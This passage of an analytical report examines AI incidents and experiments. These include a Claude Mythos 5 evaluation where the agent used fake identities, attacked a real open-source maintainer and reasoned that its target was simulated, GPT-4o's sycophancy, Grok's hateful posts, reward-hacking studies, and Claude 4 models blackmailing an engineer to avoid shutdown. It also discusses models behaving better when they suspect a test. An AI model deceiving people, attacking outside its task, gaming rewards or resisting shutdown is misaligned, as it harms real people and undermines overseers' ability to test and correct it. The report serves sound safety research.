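AISI names several conditions that contributed to the incident. The agents had open internet access. No system monitored the evaluation in real time, so the alert came afterwards from general security monitoring. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against people or deceive anyone. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution.

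Internet access is the easiest of these to assess, because an agent without it could not have reached the maintainer. AISI is running these exercises offline until it has stronger controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It has also added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

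The role of the faulty instructions is harder to assess. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with such instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden network. AISI argues that the faulty instructions do not fully explain the misconduct, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

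This shows that Mythos 5 can misbehave without faulty instructions, but correct instructions might still have changed the outcome of the worst run, where the instructions were faulty. In that run, the model turned to the open-source project only after permitted methods had failed. If the intended route had been available, it might have found the data and stopped. Testing this would require restarting the exercise with a corrected prompt, but AISI's replays start much later, when the model had already settled on the attack.

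### Editing what the model remembers

The original evaluation relied on compaction summaries in long runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI used them in its replays. The researchers generated a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns while another language model wrote the tool results. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

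Adding a new fact to a full transcript can contradict hundreds of earlier messages. Editing a summary avoids this problem because the summary is the model's only record of its past. The edit is also plausible, since a model that had found important information would probably have included it in its summary.

AISI prepared 16 edits, including statements that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that its apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people. The researchers ran 25 replays with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

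Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 edits. AISI counts preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action as continuing. The model's answers to direct questions changed much more. It took about four edits for most answers to describe an attack as harmful and out of scope. Other copies of the model still attacked when given the same summary and left to work.

AISI then added a section stating that the maintainer was a real outsider, telling the model not to attack, and asking it to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

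The summary Mythos 5 wrote called the real developers "personas". In all of these replays, even those with no other edits, the researchers replaced such wording with more neutral terms, so they did not measure replay fidelity against the original summary. This probably matters little for Mythos 5, because the neutral wording should, if anything, have made an attack less likely.

### Whether better information would have prevented the attack

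An unchanged failure rate is more informative here than it was for the package upload, because the rate here was close to 100 percent. If Mythos 5 continues in 25 of 25 replays, its true rate of continuing is probably above 89 percent. By Tian and Pearl's upper bound, the edits would then have had at most about a one in eight chance of stopping it at that point. So if the simulated replays are faithful, Mythos 5 probably would not have stopped there even if it had known the maintainer was real.

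The instruction not to attack is much more likely to have made a difference. Continuation rates were 100 percent without it and 12 percent with it, so the chance that it would have stopped the original run is 88 percent, or roughly 70 to 97 percent allowing for the small sample. One of the 16 edits had already stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, so the new section mainly added an order. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would usually put such limits in the prompt, not in a summary. A prompt might carry more authority, but it might also lose influence over a long run, as Anthropic's experiments with reminders suggest.

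An operator also could not have named this maintainer before the run. A realistic instruction would forbid any action against people or systems not listed in the task, and the replays did not test how well such a general rule works.

The edited summary still listed submitting code to the project as one of the model's next steps, despite a new note that this would not lead to the hidden data. The information might have helped more if the model had received it before choosing the project, because it might then never have written that plan. The replays therefore show how the information would have affected an agent already committed to the attack.

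### Why the model called its target simulated

Mythos 5 often said that the maintainer was part of the exercise. If this belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the causation was at least partly reversed, and that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning".

Their evidence comes from the reasons Mythos 5 gave. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers who use such assistants keep the same file. It also sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Some less capable Claude models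 made fewer invalid arguments than Mythos 5, so a lack of ability doesn't seem to explain these errors.

As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. In 18 of 25 replays, another model judged that the tool results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they supported a link in only one replay.

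On this account, correcting the belief changes the model's explanation for the attack but does not prevent the attack, which fits the results of the 16 edits. The account is still uncertain because AISI had no access to details of how Anthropic trained the model and relied heavily on what the model wrote about itself.

A simpler factor may explain part of the gap between the model's answers and its actions. A model working on a task may not consider harm unless it is asked about it directly. In the replays where models attacked, 11 to 57 percent of transcripts, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An operator might therefore get some protection by asking a separate copy of the model, before each action outside the exercise, whether the action would cause harm, and blocking it if the answer is yes. This check would work best early in a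 run, before the answers begin to drift.

Models other than Mythos 5 also showed this gap. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. For three of the six, the gap largely disappeared when they were asked instead whether the maintainer was real.

### One hundred simulated exercises

AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with an authorised target, to find out whether the July run was a one-off. Every run began with a compaction summary describing earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far each model went towards attacking an outsider, from looking into a possible target to trying to deliver a harmful payload. The last column of the table gives the main reason models wrote down when they stopped short of a full attack.

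| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver a harmful payload | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
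| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom of the table have different explanations. Opus 5.5 mostly declined to attack on principle, while GPT-5.5 mostly predicted that an attack would fail. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

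Taken at face value, the results strongly favour the newer Claude models. The sample is large, and failure rates of 60 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 imply at least a 99 percent chance that using Mythos 5.1 instead would have prevented a given attack by Mythos 5. But this calculation assumes that both models would behave in a real exercise as they did in a simulated one.

### Two kinds of awareness that distort the rates

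Simulation awareness is a model's stated belief that its surroundings or tool results are simulated. A model that believes this may do things it would not do to real people, so a test can overestimate how often it misbehaves. Evaluation awareness is a model's stated belief that someone is testing its behaviour. Here the researchers were concerned with models that suspected an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would respect the limits of the task. A model that suspects this may behave better than usual, so a test can underestimate its misbehaviour.

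Suppose an old model and a new one would each attack outsiders in 20 percent of real exercises. The old model concludes that nothing is real in half of its test runs, and it attacks in 50 percent of those. The new model suspects an alignment test in half of its test runs, and it never attacks in those. In the remaining runs, both models attack 20 percent of the time, as they would in real exercises.

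| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate in real exercises | 20% | 20% |
| Attack rate in the test | 35% | 10% |

The test results imply that using the new model would have prevented at least 71 percent of the old model's attacks, but the real rates give a lower bound of zero. The models are equally safe, but the two kinds of awareness pushed their test results in opposite directions.

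In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for every other model. The researchers therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident replays. Its 32 percent attack rate in the 100 exercises may also be higher than its rate in a real one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but part of that increase could be because it recognises simulations more often.

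Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of an alignment failure. Astra's attacks broke the limits of its task whether or not the targets were real. In July, Mythos 5 also called its target simulated when the target was a real person. OpenAI has found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

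The second problem is that the newer Claude models may recognise the replay as a test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. Its successors mentioned it much more often and attacked far less, and AISI concludes that it can't tell whether they are better aligned or better at recognising tests.

The results limit how much the models' written suspicions could explain. Opus 5.5 did not try to deliver a payload in any of its 300 runs, including any where it wrote nothing about a test. Even if it had voiced suspicion in 90 percent of them, 30 runs without voiced suspicion would remain, and its attack rate in such runs would probably be below about 10 percent, compared with Mythos 5's overall rate of 60 percent. Unless the exercises that aroused no suspicion also offered less temptation to attack, stated suspicion alone cannot account for the improvement.

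AISI's doubt is therefore mostly about awareness that never appears in a model's reasoning, which is a real possibility. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers, compared with the 2 percent of runs in which it had raised the idea unprompted. Some of that difference may come from the question, which invites the model to look for a hidden purpose. If a newer model often recognises tests without mentioning it, counting the runs in which it writes down a suspicion will not show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

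### Anthropic's analysis of the same run

Anthropic published its own analysis on 23 October, the same day as AISI. It also replayed the worst run with simulated tool results, but started from several points, including some before the attack began.

The two investigations agree that once the attack was under way, evidence that the target was real rarely made Mythos 5 stop. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the attack from its middle or late stages, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Both investigations also found that its reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue. According to ITmedia NEWS's *「Claude Mythos 5」、危害の兆候を顧みず実在の開発者を標的に* (2026), the model kept treating the maintainer as a simulated person while accepting that someone else in the same discussion was real.

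Because Anthropic started its replays earlier in the run than AISI did, it could test how the model's early reasoning affected the attack, which AISI's replays could not show. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from these early points, but in only 13 percent when the researchers edited its reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, that thought would have had at least an 84 percent chance of preventing the original attack. So although the model ignored 16 corrections late in the run, it might well have stayed within bounds if it had considered harm at the start.

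But Mythos 5's own reasoning rarely mentioned harm to real people. Before the attack, 19 passages of its reasoning weighed the route through the open-source project, and only one mentioned such harm, ITmedia NEWS reports. The edit therefore shows how thinking about harm would have affected the model's actions, but not how a developer could get the model to think about it.

The investigations differ more over newer models. When Anthropic replayed the early points with Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and an internal research model, none started the attack in more than 13 percent of replays. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, though it does not claim steady improvement across generations. AISI says only that it cannot confirm training as a cause, so the disagreement XenoSpectrum describes between the two is fairly mild.

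The results for Opus 5.5 are harder to reconcile. It never continued the attack in AISI's 225 replays from just before the code submission, but when Anthropic placed it in the middle of the attack, it stopped on its own in only 10 percent of replays. Mythos 5.1 stopped in 1 percent, and the internal research model in just over 60 percent.

Several differences in method could explain this. AISI gave Opus 5.5 a short, neutrally worded summary, while a model that continues from a transcript sees a long record of misconduct that looks like its own. That record may add to the momentum that Anthropic suspects. Anthropic's replays also included later stages of the attack, and the two teams may have counted different behaviour as stopping. Opus 5.5 may also have recognised AISI's version as a test more often, which Järviniemi and colleagues think partly explains the model's good results. Running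 both sets of starting points through the same simulator would help separate these explanations. Until then, neither figure is a reliable estimate of what Opus 5.5 would have done in July.

The agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. The teams shared findings while they worked. Both used Claude models to simulate the tools and language models to classify the results, so they could have made some of the same mistakes. Each team was also partly examining its own conduct, because AISI had designed the exercise and Anthropic had trained the model.

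### The METR reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is meant to provide a more independent view. AISI is giving it the transcripts and access it needs to review the July incident. In a separate agreement, Anthropic has asked METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, including the package upload, for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published either review as of early December 2026.

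The agreement with Anthropic gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. That information could include details of how the company trained Mythos 5 and its successors. AISI says it would need those details to explain the model's reasoning with confidence.

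## The sycophantic ChatGPT update: testing whether different training would have helped

The replays of Mythos 5 changed what the model read but not the model itself. Many proposed remedies concern training, and the direct way to test one is to build a different model. OpenAI had to explain a training-related failure in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

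### What OpenAI changed and tested

GPT-4o learned part of its behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

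In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its more specific second account, published on 2 May, suggests that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The update had done well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, describes a stronger warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's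 tone, which found the new version too sycophantic. Managers approved it anyway because users came back to it more often. A sycophancy test would therefore have prevented the release only if managers had given it more weight than they gave that warning.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

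### What the rollback shows

OpenAI's rollback was an intervention on the whole update. ChatGPT became more balanced when OpenAI restored the old model, which is good evidence that it would have been less sycophantic that weekend without the update. It is harder to say how much less, because OpenAI published no sycophancy rates for either version, and The Decoder reports that the restored version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy.

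The rollback can't show which change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs data gets 35 percent of the weight, the candid answer still wins, because its weighted advantage is 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 and the flattering answer's is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05. Now suppose another change narrows the candid answer's lead on the primary signal from 2 points to 1.5. That change alone would also leave the candid answer ahead. With both changes, the candid answer's weighted advantage falls to 0.65 × 1.5 = 0.975, and the flattering answer wins.

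In this example, undoing either change would have prevented the failure. But a rollback would look the same if the thumbs data had been enough on its own and the other changes had done nothing.

OpenAI says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them. With three changes, there are eight combinations. Testing the old model, each change alone and all three together covers five of them and leaves out the three pairs. With ten changes, there are 1,024 combinations, which is too many to train in practice.

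OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but it had no release test for sycophancy at the time. One change might therefore have caused the problem on its own rather than in combination with the others. The company could check this by running its new sycophancy tests on the separately trained versions, if it kept them. Neither account mentions running this check or retraining the model without the thumbs data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

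### Grok's instructions

Three months later, xAI traced a failure of its chatbot Grok to particular sentences in its instructions. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update from the previous night that had restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours.

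To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to see what changes. It identified three instructions: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

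xAI published no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether removing any one line was enough or all three had to go. The company also blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. Ablations of the prompt can't support the second half of that claim, because they use the same model every time. A model with different training might have received the same three lines and been merely rude.

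A successful prompt edit doesn't show that the fault came from the prompt. OpenAI's Sunday edit reduced sycophancy that came from training. The evidence that Grok's instructions caused its failure is stronger because xAI removed lines that had just been added, whereas OpenAI added new lines to compensate for the effect of training.

Prompt tests are quick because the prompt is an input. An engineer can delete a line, show the same model the same posts and count the abusive replies within the hour. Testing all eight combinations of three lines takes eight batches of replies. When Grok 4 had a separate problem a week later, xAI again edited its prompts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted a new line telling the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI.

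Each update to a model's weights depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, so the effect of a reward signal spreads through the whole model and mixes with everything the model learns afterwards. To remove that effect, a developer has to retrain from the point where the signal was introduced. To investigate what different training would have done, developers can retrain the model, look for evidence in copies saved during the original run, or estimate mathematically what retraining would have produced.

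### Retraining with one sentence changed

In the best-known retraining experiment of this kind, from November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that were open to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming, such as sabotaging safety research. The researchers then repeated the training with a system prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Those models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

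Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told it about two ways to cheat. In one condition, they added the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the prompt. In another, they repaired the environment so that cheating was impossible. They scored the trained models on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether a model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat under the ordinary prompt scored clearly worse than the others. Models that had learned to cheat under the prompt with the added sentence scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

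This supports the but-for claim that the cheating would not have spread into wider misbehaviour without the ordinary wording in training. The added sentence can also change how quickly a model starts to cheat, and so what it learns from. The experiment therefore measures the sentence's total effect and does not isolate the effect of how the model interprets cheating.

Jose and Stastny's main experiment shows why it is risky to predict such results without running the training. They tried to teach the same message earlier, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25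 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Much the same message prevented the problem at one stage of training and made it worse at another, so anyone making a claim about different training has to specify when the training changes as well as how.

A claim that different training would have helped also has to specify the test, because a retrained model that passes the usual tests may still fail in a situation that resembles its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that several remedies, including inoculation prompting, can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. When they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and 20 percent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a programming format. After inoculation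 prompting, prompts that resembled the training prompt could set off the misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on example answers, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, and the problem was smaller when the model had written the examples itself.

### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used retraining to look for the cause of a failure that Anthropic had already found. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations. Training meant to make the models behave well might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills. The third possibility was a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, so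 a model acting on its own might have fallen back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
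|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | About 3 million | 19% |

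The second and third rows are the most informative to compare. In both sets, the AI does the right thing in similar situations, and the sets differ mainly in the explanations that accompany the behaviour. The results changed little when the researchers cut the sets to equal size. The advice data also matters because it looks nothing like the tests. Training on close copies of a test can improve the score without much effect elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the model trained on advice did best in a broader assessment.

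In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, this training would have had at least a 71 percent chance of preventing a given instance of blackmail in that test.

These results show that more or better safety training would have helped. They don't by themselves show that a gap in safety training was the original cause, since good training might suppress a bad habit whatever its source. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This favours a training gap as the cause, because we would expect it if the model was falling back on stories about AI in general.

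### Following a model through training

To rule out the other two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning and compared their checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Misbehaviour did not increase in any version, so the researchers concluded that neither faulty behavioural training nor training in other skills was the source.

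That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment showed. The researchers limited the reinforcement learning to tasks meant to make the model harmless, because these were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The experiment could have shown that those tasks were backfiring, but it did not. It provides little evidence about whether training in programming or other skills had contributed to blackmail, because it didn't include such training.

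Testing checkpoints takes much less compute than retraining, since the training run is already done. Checkpoints are best for showing when a behaviour appeared. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. But many things change together during training, so a rise at step 15 doesn't identify what caused it. A lack of change across checkpoints can also mislead if one part of training makes the behaviour worse while another makes it better.

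A developer can combine the two methods by returning to a checkpoint and continuing training from it in two different ways. Both runs then share everything up to the checkpoint, including the effects of chance. This takes less compute than training from the beginning, but it can test only changes made after the checkpoint.

### Estimating the effect of removed data

Retraining once for every suspicious document would be impossible, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result. The usual starting point is the influence function. Give each training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. Let f be some measurement of the finished model, such as its error on one test answer. The prediction for a different set of weights is

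f(new weights) ≈ f(original weights) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) × (wᵢ − 1)

The term ∂f/∂wᵢ is the influence of example i, meaning how fast the measurement changes as training gives that example slightly more weight. Suppose the model's error on an answer is 2.00 and an example's influence is −0.03. Removing the example changes its weight by −1, so the predicted error rises to 2.03, which means the example was slightly reducing the error.

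This formula is easy to compute and very accurate for simple statistical models. For large neural networks, researchers had to approximate the influences, and their predictions often bore little relation to the results of retraining. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the influences exactly by working backwards through every step of the original training run. They tested the method by removing a random 1 percent of the data, retraining, and comparing the result with the prediction. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, predicted and actual errors had a rank correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative.

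The estimates become less accurate as more data is removed, and the decline is noticeable by 20 percent. This is because the formula extrapolates linearly from the original model, while the true effect of removing data is nonlinear. The method also requires training that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, which standard training often doesn't. Each measurement takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. That is worthwhile for someone who wants to know how every document influenced one bad answer, but someone who suspects only one part of the data could retrain without it instead.

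The method would be of limited use for the GPT-4o update. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on fixed sets of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the responses it learns from, so a different reward signal would also have changed the training data. Removing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal entirely is also a large change, and a linear approximation is least accurate for large changes.

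### Two runs from the same recipe

Retraining a model can change its behavior even if only the random seed differs. Training uses random numbers to order the data, often to set the initial weights, and in reinforcement learning also to choose the model's responses. Small early differences then build on one another. For example, a model that happens to try a cheat early gets rewarded for it and tries it more often, while another may find an honest solution first.

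Training the same model twice with the same recipe can produce large differences in behavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI repeated Anthropic's reward-hacking study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When they trained one small model twice with the same recipe, one copy framed a colleague in 65 percent of tests and the other in 39 percent. In a variant of the training, the two rates were 44 and 71 percent.

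If a developer had changed something between the first two runs, the drop from 65 to 39 percent would have looked like a successful remedy. Asking each model thousands more questions would not expose the mistake, because that only measures the same two models more precisely. The developer would need more training runs. If those two rates are typical of the spread between runs, the standard deviation is about 18 points, and even five runs of each recipe would leave a standard error of about 12 points on the difference between their average rates.

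This may be why Golechha and colleagues could not confirm the benefit of inoculation prompting. In their experiments, a prompt that invited the model to cheat gave the highest average misbehaviour, the opposite of Anthropic's result. They accept that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this. Jose and Stastny's replication is more convincing because they treated each training run as one observation. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the actual division, between models with and without the synthetic documents, gave the largest difference. The probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 126, or about 0.008.

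How much the seed matters depends on the model and on the behaviour.

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small model's harmfulness score came out at 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Further training made every model in the study more harmful, so the direction was reliable even though the size was not.
- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the training recipes. The language in which the model reasoned did not vary at all.
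- *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five repeated runs whose spread was small next to the effects under study, typically 30 to 60 percentage points.

Larger models may be more consistent from one training run to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, while the smaller models' never did. But agreement was better for common words than for rare ones, and the failures investigators care about are usually rare.

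Training each recipe with several seeds shows how the recipes compare on average. To find out how one particular model would have turned out, an investigator also has to hold that model's random choices fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the data order and initial weights so that only changes to the data can affect the result. Using the same seed helps less in reinforcement learning, because the two models soon write different responses.

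### The search for a cause in Mythos 5's training

Anthropic used several of these methods to look for the source of Mythos 5's tendency to find reasons to continue, which AISI called motivated reasoning and Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause.

An automated classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7 percent in the middle and 2.0 percent late. Most commonly, the model decided to break a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. These episodes came mostly from computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. In that group of tasks, the rate fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late.

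Anthropic infers that reinforcement learning did not consistently encourage the behaviour. The figures support this for behaviour during training, but they don't rule out that the faulty tasks contributed, because the rate might have fallen further without them. Behaviour that is rare in training can also appear elsewhere, as the experiments on reward hacking demonstrate. A direct test would be to retrain the model without those tasks and with everything else unchanged, which Anthropic does not report doing.

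Its most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers returned to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training with more alignment environments, which are tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one type, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The researchers then scored biased reasoning on a scale of 1 to 10 across 12 simulated scenarios not used in training.

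| Model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint at the fork | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

The effect of the added environments is the 1.3-point difference between the two branches, not the full drop from 5.2 to 2.8, because the score also fell without them. The result supports the claim that more of this training would have made Mythos 5 less prone to biased reasoning, but it appears to rest on one training run per branch, so some of the 1.3 points could be luck.

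A lower score on biased reasoning would not necessarily have prevented the package upload either. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored worse than Mythos 5 on this measure, yet they did serious harm in only 21 and 22 percent of runs of the simulated hacking exercise, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. Something besides biased reasoning must explain the difference in harm rates.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models in the simulated coding tasks that required crossing a boundary. It had trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat, and that version attacked a simulated outside company in 38 percent of runs of another exercise. This shows that learning to cheat can be enough to produce such attacks, but not that this is what happened to Mythos 5, which never attacked in the same exercise.

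Anthropic is more confident about a decision it made before releasing Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with a few early alignment environments and another without them, because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Training for the second version also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

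The fork experiment makes that plausible, but besides the environments, the two versions also differed in a penalty for asking questions, which could itself have made the model less likely to stop and check whether a target was real. Training a version with the environments and the penalty would separate the two changes. If Anthropic still has the first version, it could start by running that model through the simulated hacking exercise, which would take less work than training a new one.
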